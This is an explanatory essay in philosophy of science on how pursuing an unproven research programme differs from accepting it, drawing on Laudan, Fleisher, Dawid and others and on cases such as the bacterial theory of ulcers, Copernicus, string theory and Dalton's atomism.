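# Pursuit-worthiness versus acceptance: deciding which unproven research programmes deserve work

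## What it means to accept a theory and what it means to pursue one

Philosophers of science distinguish accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, or as the best one available, because of the evidence for it. To pursue a theory is to work on it by developing, applying and testing it, which doesn't require believing it. A theory is pursuit-worthy if it deserves further work, given what that work may yield and the resources it requires. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew the distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), and most of the later literature starts from that book, although Charles Sanders Peirce had written about the economics of choosing hypotheses long before.

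The distinction matters in practice because scientists and their funders have to commit time and money before they have enough evidence to judge a theory. Young theories are often unlikely to be true, but that does not settle whether anyone should work on them.

### The problem of innovation

A new theory almost always starts with less support than its established rival, which has had years of tests, corrections and applications. The new theory has only a few suggestive results and a list of difficulties. If every scientist worked only on the best-supported theory, nobody would do the work needed to build support for a new one, and the established theory would remain in place even if a better one were within reach. Science does replace its theories, so some scientists must work on theories with less support. Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan asked in 1989 how this could be rational if the standards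 for accepting a theory are as demanding as philosophers want them to be. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, treats their question, the problem of innovation, as the central puzzle behind the debate. Either these scientists acted against good reasons, or there are good reasons for working on a theory that are not reasons for believing it.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that nobody could demand credentials from a new theory. He wrote that asking for a guarantee of performance before research begins puts the cart before the horse, since only the research could supply the guarantee. Fischer agrees that no guarantee is available but denies that scientists are left with only hope. Similarly, a teacher can have grounds for expecting that a promising student will be able to answer every exam question, even though the student cannot do so yet.

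Raising or lowering the standard for accepting a theory does not help either. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, explained why in a passage that Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer quote and criticise in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*. If the standard were low, scientists would move from one attractive view to the next without allowing time to defend the older theory. If it were high, no rational scientist would try out a new theory for long enough to show what it could do. Kuhn's solution was to let rational scientists disagree, so that some work on the new theory while others stay with the old.

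### Why promise fits neither discovery nor justification

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers would have said that the puzzle was not theirs to solve. They relied on a distinction that goes back to Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague, fluctuates and skips steps. The theory of knowledge therefore studies a substitute, a "rational reconstruction", which connects the starting point of a piece of thinking to its result by justifiable steps. A mathematician's published proof comes close to such a reconstruction, and it may look nothing like how the mathematician found the theorem. Reichenbach called the two sides of this contrast the context of discovery and the context of justification.

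Later philosophers used the contrast to limit the scope of their discipline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, they held that new ideas come from intuitive leaps, and that psychologists and sociologists may describe these leaps but no one can set norms for them. They thought philosophers should study only whether the evidence supports an idea once someone has had it. Reichenbach's own view was more complicated. Laudan read the two contexts as two accounts of the same episode rather than as successive stages of research. One is a full historical narrative, and the other is a purely epistemic account that leaves out whatever had no bearing on whether the hypothesis was true, even if it was rational in its own right.

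On either reading, promise belongs neither to the context of discovery nor to the context of justification. A scientist who decides to spend five years on a hypothesis usually does so after someone has thought of it, and can defend the decision with reasons that colleagues may criticise, so the decision isn't mysterious. But those reasons need not show that the hypothesis is true, and they fall outside the context of justification if it covers only how evidence bears on truth. Fischer adds that scientists also judge promise before discovery, when they decide where to look for new insights.

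Philosophers differ over how pursuit fits into Reichenbach's division between discovery and justification. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) treats pursuit as one half of what Reichenbach called justification. Šešelja and colleagues describe it as a mixture of the two, because it involves developing a theory, as discovery does, and asking whether a scientist has good reason to do so, as justification does. The difference matters little, since both accounts allow rational argument about what to work on, which the old division had ruled out.

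### Laudan's two contexts

Laudan wrote after Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had stopped judging scientific theories one at a time. Kuhn's paradigm is the body of generalisations, metaphysical commitments, values and model solutions that a scientific community shares. In ordinary times the community uses its paradigm to solve problems and does not test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* describes Lakatos's research programme as a sequence of theories with a "hard core" that researchers hold fixed and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they may alter. Laudan preferred the term "research tradition" and let even the core commitments change over time. Below, "research programme" means any family of theories and methods that people develop over time around shared core commitments.

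The larger unit matters for pursuit because a scientist who takes up a new idea seldom expects it to survive in its first form. The theory a community eventually accepts may be a heavily revised version of the one somebody first thought worth trying.

According to Laudan, scientists in the context of acceptance choose one of several competing theories and research traditions to treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they choose which ones to work on, and these are often "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems, but they may rationally pursue one that is currently solving problems faster than its rivals. A young tradition can do this even if it has solved far fewer problems in total, so a scientist can rationally leave the established theory to work on it without accepting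 it.

If pursuit required the same things as acceptance, only less of them, the established theory would also meet the standard, and by a wider margin than the newcomer. Fischer concludes that solving the problem of innovation requires separate criteria, on which a theory that nobody should yet accept can score higher than one that everybody accepts. Laudan proposes speed of problem-solving as one such criterion, but the distinction between the contexts of acceptance and pursuit can stand even if his proposal fails.

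*Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) ties accepting a theory to believing that it gives the best available explanation, and that it fits the observable facts or solves the problems of its field more effectively than any other. Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories describe unobservable things correctly, add that the theory is at least approximately true and that the entities it mentions exist. Pursuing a theory requires none of these beliefs. Whitt's examples come from nineteenth-century chemistry, where many researchers used John Dalton's atomic theory for decades while declining to accept it. The chemist Edward Frankland refused to be a "blind believer" in atoms but kept using the theory "as a useful ladder". In the 1880s, J. H. van 't Hoff made the opposite judgement about the kinetic-molecular theory. He thought that, measured by its fruits, it barely paid the 4 per cent interest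 then current, which is a complaint about the return on effort and leaves open whether the theory is true.

*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer 2025) adopts Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit as a first approximation. On this definition, to pursue a hypothesis is to formulate it as precisely as possible, relate it to other hypotheses, apply it to new areas, and draw out its consequences and test them. Achinstein expressly does not require the scientist to believe the hypothesis, think it probable, or even think it more probable than before. Whitt's notion is somewhat wider, because it also covers people who use a theory in part of their research without trying to improve it. Examples are Frankland's ladder and the use of quantum mechanics to build theories in chemistry.

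"Acceptance" is harder to define than "pursuit" because philosophers have used it in quite different ways. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein 2021) collects several of these uses. For Bas van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it fits the observable facts and committing to meet future phenomena using its concepts. Kuhn counted fruitfulness, the capacity to disclose new phenomena, among the marks of an adequate theory. Catherine Elgin requires only a willingness to use a claim as a premise when one's aims are cognitive. Each of these definitions makes a theory's present standing depend partly on its future usefulness. On van Fraassen's, a scientist who accepts a theory has already taken on a commitment about future research, which partly settles whether to pursue it. Lichtenstein avoids this problem by speaking of a theory's "success", meaning how well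 it meets explanatory and epistemic goals now. Acceptance is used here in a similarly narrow sense, which depends on the evidence so far and commits nobody to a programme of work.

### How the two judgements come apart

Ernan McMullin argued in 1976 that a theory's potential for research does not indicate how well the evidence supports it. He also suggested that the greater a theory's potential, "the more problematic its present epistemic status may well be", since so much of the theory is still untested suggestion.

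The bacterial theory of peptic ulcers has become a standard example of a theory that deserved pursuit before it deserved acceptance. In 1980, the medical consensus was that excess acid, often due to stress, caused these sores in the stomach and upper intestine. According to Fleisher, this consensus was supported by a great deal of research, several reasonably effective treatments, and a landmark 1954 study suggesting that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. The 1954 result turned out to be misleading, but in 1980 it was real evidence and doctors were right to give it weight.

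*Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reconstructs what happened next in enough detail to date pursuit and acceptance separately. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a biopsy from a patient's stomach. Barry Marshall, who was training in internal medicine, joined Warren in 1981 and designed a study of 100 patients. The results, which came in October 1982, showed that only people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, carried the bacteria, and that all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them. In January 1983 Marshall submitted the findings to the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting but rejected his.

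It was reasonable not to accept the theory at first. The bacteria might have settled in tissue that something else had damaged, and Marshall and Warren wrote in 1984 that a study like theirs could not prove cause and effect. Much stronger evidence came from a trial that they and several colleagues published in 1988. They randomly assigned 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection to an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth preparation, each with either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of the patients in whom the team could no longer detect the bacteria, compared with 61 per cent of those who stayed infected. Over the next twelve months, ulcers returned in 21 per cent of the patients without continuing infection and in 84 per cent of the others.

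Critics objected that the bismuth might have healed the ulcers in some way other than killing the bacteria. In 1993 an Austrian team answered this objection by testing a treatment without bismuth. Ulcers recurred in 2 per cent of patients who took antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, and in 85 per cent of those who took the acid-reducing drug alone. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. One critic, John Graham, was still unconvinced because nobody had yet produced an ulcer by giving a subject the cultured bacteria, which was the classical test.

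More than eleven years thus passed between the first systematic results and the panel's verdict. For much of that time it made sense to work on the theory, even though the evidence did not yet justify the profession in adopting it. Marshall himself was convinced by 1983, however, so Frankland is a better example of a researcher who knowingly pursued a theory without accepting it.

A theory can also be well supported but leave little further work to do. Thomas Nickles, in a comparison that Fischer takes up, set David Hilbert's work on invariants beside James Watson and Francis Crick's structure of DNA. Invariants are algebraic expressions that stay the same under a change of coordinates. Both achievements solved long-standing problems and deserved acceptance. Hilbert's results ended a research programme, while the structure of DNA started a new field because it suggested how genetic material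 could copy itself. The DNA case shows that McMullin's remark about potential and poor standing describes a tendency at most, since a theory may have both strong support and a great deal of work ahead of it. It also shows that people have to decide whether to keep working on theories they already accept, although Laudan's presentation can leave the impression that pursuit comes before acceptance.

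Acceptance and pursuit also differ when rival theories contradict each other. A scientist who accepted both theories would knowingly believe two things that cannot both be true. Yet Laudan pointed out that the same scientist can work alternately in two inconsistent traditions. Achinstein's definition explains why there is no conflict. Drawing out the consequences of a hypothesis means finding out what would follow if it were true, and a scientist can do that for both rivals without contradiction. Doing so may even be useful, since nobody can design an experiment to decide between two theories before working out what each of them predicts. The practical difficulty is that the two pursuits compete for the scientist's time.

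### Worth pursuing for whom, compared with what, and judged when

Šešelja and colleagues propose that it is rational for *Y* to pursue *X* if and only if pursuing *X* serves the set of goals *Z*. Saying only that a theory is worth pursuing therefore leaves out who should pursue it and for which goals. People who seem to disagree about a theory's promise sometimes have a different *X*, *Y* or *Z* in mind.

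*X* may be a theory, a phenomenon or a piece of technology, and the criteria depend on which it is. A new instrument should be useful and easy to handle, while a theory has to offer explanations. The goals *Z* may be purely epistemic, such as better explanations and more accurate descriptions, or they may include ethical and social aims. A project can serve the epistemic goals well and the ethical ones badly, for instance because its experiments are cruel. Critics then have reason to ask for other methods, but the cruelty alone doesn't show that the theory is barren.

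A theory is worth pursuing in the communal sense if it is in a scientific field's interest that somebody pursue it. Whether it is worth pursuing for an individual also depends on that person's training, equipment and aims. Acceptance does not divide as easily into communal and individual senses. If one chemist accepts a theory that the rest of the field rejects, the disagreement needs explaining, whereas nobody needs to explain why a chemist does not work on every promising theory in chemistry.

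Two sorts of statement correspond to these two senses. A research directive tells a particular scientist or group what to work on. An evaluative stance is an opinion about whether work on a theory would benefit the field, and holding one doesn't oblige anyone to do the work. Fischer, a philosopher, can consider empirical climate research highly worthwhile without taking it up. Šešelja and colleagues apply the distinction to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which a number of earth scientists in the 1910s and 1920s considered not even worth investigating. Whether Wegener had good reasons to work on drift depends partly on his personal interests and motives, but whether the geologists of the time should have wanted somebody to work on it depends only on the theory's epistemic merits.

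Šešelja and colleagues return to Kuhn's claim that science needs rational disagreement if anyone is to try out new theories. One scientist's conclusion "I should pursue the old theory" does not contradict another's "I should pursue the new one". The two scientists may agree that both theories deserve work and divide it between them. This breaks the link Kuhn saw between shared standards and uniform research, but it does not show that scientists who rate several theories as worthy of pursuit will spread out over them, since they may agree that three approaches merit attention and all choose the same one.

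Judgements of promise can also be absolute or comparative. An absolute judgement says whether the likely gain from a project justifies the effort at all. A comparative one ranks the project against other uses of the same effort. The ranking may have gaps, because one theory can do better on one criterion and its rival on another, with no grounds for putting either criterion first. Ranking projects individually also doesn't always identify the best set to fund. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a funder for whom the top-ranked theories are *T*₁ and *T*₃, with *T*₂ somewhat behind. If *T*₃ would consume the entire budget while *T*₁ and *T*₂ together fit within it, the funder may do better to back that pair than *T*₃ alone. They also warn that it would be circular for a funder to mark a proposal down because it will probably not get the money, since the funder decides whether it does. The funder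 has to consider how the work would go if it were funded.

Finally, a judgement of pursuit-worthiness can be ex-ante, based on what people knew when they chose, or post-hoc, based on how the work turned out. Only ex-ante judgements can guide a decision or bear on whether it was rational, because the outcome is unknown at the time and depends partly on luck. Post-hoc judgements are still useful, since a programme's record is some evidence about its future, but a historian who applies present standards to a past choice risks anachronism. In the ulcer case, Marshall and Warren later won a Nobel prize, but that does not show whether they chose well in 1982. The case for their choice has to rest on what they had then: bacteria in all 13 duodenal ulcer patients, drugs that relieved ulcers without curing them, and a hypothesis that doctors could test with a course of antibiotics.

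## Telling reasons to pursue from reasons to believe

Marshall and Warren had two kinds of reason for working on the bacterial theory of ulcers. Finding bacteria in their ulcer patients made it more probable that bacteria cause ulcers. Doctors could also test the theory with antibiotics, which was a good reason to work on it but did not make it more probable, since they could have tested a false theory the same way. Anyone choosing what to pursue should first separate these kinds of reason. Otherwise they may mistake an exciting theory for a well-supported one, or conclude that nobody should study a theory because it is poorly supported.

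### Reasons that favour work without being evidence

Fleisher uses a common definition of evidence, on which a fact is evidence for a theory if and only if it raises the probability that the theory is true. He contrasts evidence with what he calls inquisitive reasons. An inquisitive reason favours an action because it would probably help an inquiry succeed, provided that it helps "in the right kind of way". He leaves open whether success means truth, knowledge or understanding.

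Most testable theories are false, so learning that a theory is testable hardly raises its probability. Testability is a reason to work on a theory because a test brings new evidence whatever the result. Much of the value of testing comes from cases where the theory fails and researchers can stop relying on it.

Analogies can help in a similar way. Physicists who pictured a gas as a swarm of billiard balls could use what they knew about colliding balls to derive predictions about gases, and they would have learned something even if a prediction failed. An analogy can also make a theory easier to develop. Some philosophers think that a good analogy also lends a theory a little support, but Fleisher needs only the weaker claim that the analogy's value for research exceeds any such support.

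Some facts are reasons to work on a theory even though they are evidence against it. An anomaly, a fact that the theory explains badly, counts against the theory but also shows researchers where to work. Edward Morley kept looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after his experiment with Albert Michelson failed to detect it. He never found it, but he greatly improved the design of such experiments.

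Neglect of a theory can also be both evidence against it and a reason to work on it. Fleisher supposes, for illustration, that a reasonable doctor in 1980 would have given the bacterial theory a 15 per cent chance of being true, while almost nobody was working on it. The neglect was some evidence against the theory, because experts had presumably judged it unlikely, but it also meant that one more researcher could contribute a great deal. By itself, though, neglect would be a reason to pursue every crank theory, so Fleisher requires the theory to be a live option, with some evidence in its favour or a good answer to the evidence against it. People who believe in a flat Earth have no such answer. Marshall and Warren had seen the bacteria, and they could answer the 1954 study that seemed to rule them out, because it had not used the silver stain that makes them visible.

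### The sandwich shop

Fleisher argues that a reason to pursue a theory can be epistemic. Many epistemologists hold that only evidence can be an epistemic reason, which would make a reason to pursue a theory merely practical, like a reason to take a better-paid job. Fleisher imagines an archaeologist who cares about the weather and not about the truth, and who is choosing between two hypotheses about the origin of a pottery style. One would let him work in a pleasant climate but already has plenty of researchers. The other would take him somewhere cold, and almost nobody is working on it. The archaeologist would rather work at the warm site, but colleagues could still fault him as an inquirer for choosing it, just as they could fault someone who ignored evidence because the truth didn't interest him.

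In a second case, Sammy is a scientist who gets slightly more done on afternoons when she has had a good sandwich. She can pursue theory A in a lab near her favourite sandwich shop or theory B in a lab with no good sandwiches nearby. Being near the shop would make her inquiry more successful, but it seems absurd to count that as an epistemic reason to pursue theory A. Fleisher added the phrase "in the right kind of way" to his definition to exclude such reasons.

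He explains the exclusion by the limits of human deliberation. A scientist who tried to weigh every small influence on her work, from blood sugar to the local sports team's results, would never reach a decision. If she considered only a few, she would probably give them too much weight. Researchers therefore do better to follow a general rule that leaves food, weather and views out of the choice between theories.

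Fischer points out that this explanation depends on the reason being weak. If campus food greatly affected how much researchers achieved, Fleisher's reasoning would let it count as an inquisitive reason. That seems right, since a rule meant to save attention has no purpose when the consideration is large, and Fleisher allows that such rules may have exceptions. It would still be odd to say that campus food makes theory A more worthy of pursuit, because worse food wouldn't make the theory less scientifically interesting. Fischer therefore separates the pursuit-worthiness of a theory from that of the wider research context, which includes the people, equipment and logistics. Someone choosing between two labs should consider a large difference in working conditions, but that difference should usually be left out when asking which theory a whole field should develop. Fischer warns that the line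 is harder to draw for experiments.

### What Copernicus and his opponents disagreed about

Historical disputes that look like disagreements about which theory is true may partly be about which theory is more worth pursuing. Lichtenstein argues that this happened in sixteenth-century astronomy. The established Ptolemaic system put the Earth at the centre, while Copernicus put the Sun there. To predict the planets' positions, the Ptolemaic system used epicycles, small circles whose centres travel along larger ones, and equants, off-centre points around which a planet's motion is uniform.

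Kuhn thought that astronomers shared values such as simplicity and consistency but interpreted and weighed them differently. The Copernican system gave a simple account of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. But it needed epicycles of its own to match the accuracy of the best Earth-centred models, and it contradicted the accepted physics of Aristotle, which relied on a stationary, central Earth to explain why stones fall.

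Lichtenstein objects that Copernicus had no finished Sun-centred system to prefer when he began. His dissatisfaction with Ptolemaic astronomy would not alone have led him to abandon it. He also had to forecast how research would go, judging that further revision was unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by reorganising it from the ground up.

After Copernicus published his system in 1543, astronomers agreed to a fair extent about its merits and defects. Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg admired how Copernicus calculated without equants, and tried to use his techniques in Earth-centred systems. Jean-Baptiste Morin later did the same with Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits. The conflict with Aristotle's physics troubled people on both sides. It put some astronomers off the theory, but Galileo and others treated it as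 a problem to solve and began developing a physics for a moving Earth.

One could object that Brahe and the others chose as they did simply because they believed that the Earth stands still. Lichtenstein grants that an astronomer's confidence in a central Earth should affect which programme he pursues, but denies that the choice depends on that confidence alone. His argument is most convincing for Copernicus's first steps, when there was no rival system to accept. It is harder to apply to Copernicus's opponents. An astronomer who was sure that the Earth is at rest had reason both to reject the Copernican system and to expect little from developing it, and we cannot tell from the historical record how much each reason contributed to his choice.

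### Can string theory gain support without experiments?

The current dispute over string theory is harder to settle because the two sides disagree about which kind of reason they are discussing. The theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings in a space-time of ten dimensions. Physicists hope it will unite gravity with the other three fundamental forces. A direct test would require far more energy than any particle accelerator can reach. The theory also has around 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe. Many physicists have nevertheless trusted it for decades.

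Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, defends some of this trust. He uses the Bayesian definition of confirmation, on which evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* if and only if

*P*(*H* | *E*) > *P*(*H*),

meaning that *H* is more probable given *E* than it was before. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent would count. Dawid applies the definition to a theory's viability instead of its truth. A theory is viable up to a certain energy, for example, if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect up to that energy. Confirmation is non-empirical when it comes from observations of a kind that the theory itself could not predict.

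He offers three arguments of this kind:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have looked hard and for a long time for another theory that solves the same problem, and have found none.
- **Meta-induction.** Earlier theories in the field that met certain conditions tended to turn out viable, and the new theory meets them too.
- **Unexpected explanatory interconnections.** Physicists developed the theory to solve one problem and then found that it also explained others.

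In an ordinary test, a successful prediction makes a theory more probable by eliminating rivals that conflict with the result. Dawid's arguments support a theory less directly, through the hypothesis that only a few theories could fit the data in the field. If that is true, a long search for alternatives is more likely to fail, and the theory physicists already have is more likely to be the viable one. A failed search therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis, and with it the probability of the theory.

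Dawid rejects appeals to beauty and to the gut feelings of famous physicists as sources of confidence, because they are vague and are not based on any observation of the world outside the theory. He also says that none of his three arguments is strong enough alone, and that no theory in any science has ever gained conclusive confirmation in this way.

Many physicists objected nonetheless. Rovelli (2016) argued in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* that relying too much on such evidence makes science less reliable, and that string theory illustrates the danger. Part of the disagreement was over the word "confirmed", which theoretical physicists often reserve for theories that experiments have established beyond reasonable doubt.

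Cabrera (2021), in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, traces much of the controversy to a failure on both sides to separate belief from pursuit. Saying that physicists have "a high degree of trust" in string theory may mean that they think it is true or that they think it deserves their commitment. On the first reading, Dawid attributes to string theorists a confidence that most of them would disown on reflection. On the second, physics has not undergone the methodological revolution Dawid described in an earlier book, because scientists never had agreed rules for pursuit to overturn.

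Cabrera therefore recasts all three arguments as reasons to pursue string theory. If it is the only serious candidate, it makes sense to keep working on it, since the work may remove its problems or lead to something better. Its resemblance to earlier successful theories supports pursuing it by analogy. Its unexpected explanations are a reason to pursue it because scientists want theories that explain a great deal. Rune Nyrup similarly argues in his doctoral thesis that explanatory reasoning in general mainly provides reasons for pursuing hypotheses. Duerr and Fischer also deny that judging a theory worth pursuing is a form of confirmation.

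Dawid accepts in reply that physicists may choose a theory for strategic reasons, such as its being the easiest to develop. But he thinks these reasons often conflict and can settle the choice only if the alternatives are about equally promising. In his view, a strong commitment to one theory has to rest on grounds for thinking it viable. He adds that a probable answer can be worth having for its own sake. For example, it is worth knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody can prove it. Medical researchers may care only about getting a tested cure, but fundamental physicists seek knowledge and may wait longer than a generation for a decisive experiment.

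Cabrera and Dawid disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cabrera grants that Dawid and two colleagues have proved that, on certain assumptions, a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability. Showing that the failed search is a reason to pursue the theory does not cancel that support, because the same fact can be both a reason for pursuit and evidence of truth. Cabrera's stronger argument is that nobody has shown the increase to be large enough to justify believing string theory.

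The no-alternatives argument also depends on how hard physicists have looked for alternatives. If most of them work on string theory, their failure to find many rivals is unsurprising and gives the theory little support. Someone who relies on the argument should therefore want more people to look for alternatives. *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (Dawid 2020) likewise holds that taking this kind of confirmation seriously favours pursuing alternative research programmes over suppressing them.

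### How probability enters both judgements

Probability matters for pursuit as well as for acceptance, which is one reason people confuse the two. Work on a theory is usually more likely to succeed when the theory is more likely to be true. This may seem to imply that nobody should pursue a theory unless its probability exceeds a modest threshold, such as 10 or 20 per cent.

Cabrera shows that such a rule would forbid much good science. General relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other in their present forms, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet physicists are right to work on both. Climate scientists have learned from models in which the ocean is infinitely deep. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that point up or down and influence their neighbours. Physicists know that real magnets are far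 more complicated, but the model is still worth studying because it helps them understand how small local influences can together make a whole material magnetic.

A defender of the threshold could reply that people who study the Ising model are investigating whether a grid of arrows behaves like a magnet in certain respects, which it may well do. They are not investigating whether magnets really are such grids. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the original rule. What matters for pursuit is the probability that the work will achieve its aim, which may differ greatly from the probability that the theory is true.

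High probability can even be a sign that a theory has little to offer. Cabrera compares Newton's theory of gravity, *T*, with the bare combination of Galileo's law of falling bodies, *C*₁, and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, *C*₂. If *T* entails both, as Cabrera assumes, then *T* cannot be true unless they are, and so

*P*(*T*) ≤ *P*(*C*₁ and *C*₂).

Newton's theory covers more of the world than a narrower theory would, so it has more ways of being wrong, but that wider scope made it worth developing. By contrast, the statement that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is almost certainly true but gives scientists nothing to investigate.

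In a later paper, *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher argues that the chance that an improbable theory is true cannot alone justify the risk of pursuing it. Pursuing it must also offer other benefits to inquiry. A theory's improbability still counts against pursuing it. If the bacterial theory of ulcers had been false, a good trial would have saved other researchers from pursuing it, but would not have led to a cure.

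### Questions for sorting reasons

Evidence for a theory is usually also a reason to work on it, but a reason to work on it need not be evidence. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Would the reason still count if everybody knew that the theory was false?
- Would it make the theory more probable to an onlooker who will never work on it?
- Would it favour any other theory equally well if the same people studied it in the same place?

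If the answer to the first question is yes, the reason has some force that does not depend on the theory's truth. A no is less informative. For testability the answer is no, because nobody needs to test a theory already known to be false, yet testability is hardly evidence that a theory is true. The second question is needed for such cases. The third identifies reasons that belong to the research context.

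The philosopher Dean Rickles has argued that string theory's contributions to mathematics should increase our confidence in the theory. The resulting theorems would remain true and useful even if strings did not exist, so they are a reason to continue the work, but it is doubtful that they are also a reason to believe the theory. Even Dawid, who wants to widen what counts as confirmation, is unconvinced. He points out that spaces of many dimensions were probably fruitful for nineteenth-century mathematicians precisely because they went beyond what seemed physically realistic.

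The discovery of bacteria in all 13 ulcer patients gives the opposite result. It should have made an onlooker more confident in the bacterial theory, and it would have been much less interesting if doctors had known that bacteria do not cause ulcers. It was a reason to pursue the theory because it was evidence for it. An excellent microscope in the lab next door would have served many other projects equally well. It may be a good reason to join that lab, but it is not evidence about what causes ulcers.

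People confuse the two kinds of reason in both directions. The physicist Peter Woit was surprised that prominent string theorists did not treat the theory's lack of predictions as a reason to give it up. As Cabrera replies, the lack of predictions is a reason not to believe the theory, but it does not follow that physicists should stop working on it. To show that they should stop, a critic would have to argue that more work is unlikely to produce predictions, or that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. Lee Smolin, another critic, comes closer to this argument. He grants that string theory is worth studying but thinks it gets too large a share of the field's attention.

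The opposite mistake is to let enthusiasm for the work raise one's confidence in the theory. In 2016 the string theorist Joseph Polchinski calculated a 98.5 per cent probability that string theory is correct. Cabrera doubts that Polchinski meant the figure very seriously, because he went on to say that the real point was the fascinating physics to explore. Fascinating physics is a good reason to work on string theory, but it does not make the theory more likely to be true.

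## Signs that an unproven theory is promising

Nearly every theory fascinates its supporters, so scientists and funders choosing between theories need signs of promise that outsiders can check. Some signs that philosophers have proposed come from a theory's record, such as how fast researchers have been solving problems with it. Others can be present before a theory has any record, such as a good analogy or a practical way to test it.

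### Laudan's rate of progress

Laudan's sign of promise was a tradition's rate of progress. If its researchers have solved *n* problems in the last *t* years, the rate over that period is

*r* = *n* / *t*.

The problems include facts that need explaining and conceptual problems, such as a contradiction within a theory. Fischer finds the idea plausible because a fast-moving field keeps raising new questions, some of which are likely to be easy. Researchers have probably already answered the easy questions in a field where little has happened for a long time.

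Laudan's example is the atomic theory that Dalton published in 1808. Most chemists then relied on the theory of elective affinities, according to which each substance combines more readily with some substances than with others. That theory had been gathering support for a century and explained many reactions, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton's theory gave chemists new work to do, because they could try to calculate the relative weights of atoms from the weights of the elements in a compound.

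Dalton assumed that all atoms of an element have the same weight, and that the smallest part of a compound always contains the same number of atoms of each element. These assumptions imply that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by weight, which chemists already knew. They also imply that when two elements form more than one compound, the proportions in these compounds differ by simple ratios. For instance, one of the two common oxides of carbon contains twice as much oxygen per gram of carbon as the other. Chalmers points out in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* that this second law was new and that experiments soon confirmed it.

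Chalmers doubts that the theory achieved much more than that. Chemists could not calculate atomic weights without knowing how many atoms of each element a compound contained, and they could not work out those numbers without the atomic weights. Water contains eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. If it has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it has two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom, the figure is 16. Dalton assumed that compounds are as simple as the measurements allow, so he chose 8. His rule did not even determine which of the two oxides of carbon had two atoms and which had three.

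In his books, Dalton finishes the chemistry of each compound before ending the section with a suggestion about its atoms. Chalmers finds no evidence there that the atomic theory guided research fruitfully. He gives more credit to the chemical formulae that Jöns Jacob Berzelius introduced in 1813. A chemist could read H₂O as two portions of hydrogen for every portion of oxygen without believing in atoms.

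It was still no mistake to take up Dalton's theory in 1808, since it had just yielded a new law that turned out to be correct. But its rate of progress is hard to measure, because we have to decide which tradition deserves the credit for each solved problem. If chemists could have done most of the later work with formulae and scales alone, atomism's lead over its rivals was smaller than Laudan's example suggests.

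### A rate that depends on the period

Even when it is clear which tradition solved which problems, the comparison can depend on how far back one counts. Suppose an old tradition has solved 200 problems, 2 of them in the last ten years and 1 in the last five. A newcomer has solved 10, all of them in the first half of the last decade. The newcomer leads over the last ten years, but the old tradition leads over the last five and over its whole history.

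| Measure | Old tradition | Newcomer | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in total | 200 | 10 | Old tradition |
| Problems per year, last ten years | 2/10 = 0.2 | 10/10 = 1 | Newcomer |
| Problems per year, last five years | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0/5 = 0 | Old tradition |

By Laudan's standards, a scientist should accept the old tradition because it has solved more problems in total. Over the last ten years, the new tradition has solved problems five times as fast, which makes it rational to pursue. But it has solved none in the last five years, so the old tradition, which has kept a steady pace, is ahead over that period.

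Laudan does not say which period to use. Fischer notes that particle physics looks stagnant if you count only the years since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but highly successful if you include the twentieth century. Small numbers of results also make the comparison less reliable. One more solution in the last five years would have brought the newcomer level with the old tradition, and two would have put it ahead. A funder who compares rates should therefore try several periods and be wary if the order depends on one or two results.

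### Other objections to the rate of progress

A new theory has no rate of progress yet, so Laudan's criterion can explain why later scientists joined a programme but not why the first ones did. Fischer concludes that the criterion does not really solve the problem of innovation, which was Laudan's reason for introducing it.

A high rate of progress also may not continue. The newcomer in the example may have run out of easy problems five years ago, or its researchers may have spent those years on a hard problem that they are about to solve, and the rate would be the same in both cases. This matters because Laudan treats a higher rate as sufficient for rational pursuit. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised that claim in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with the controversy over cognitive science in mind.

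Problems are also hard to count. Laudan wanted to weight them by importance, but people who disagree about whether a programme deserves work usually disagree about the importance of its problems too. In the example, if the old tradition's supporters hold that each of its 2 recent solutions is worth more than 5 of the newcomer's, the old tradition leads over ten years as well.

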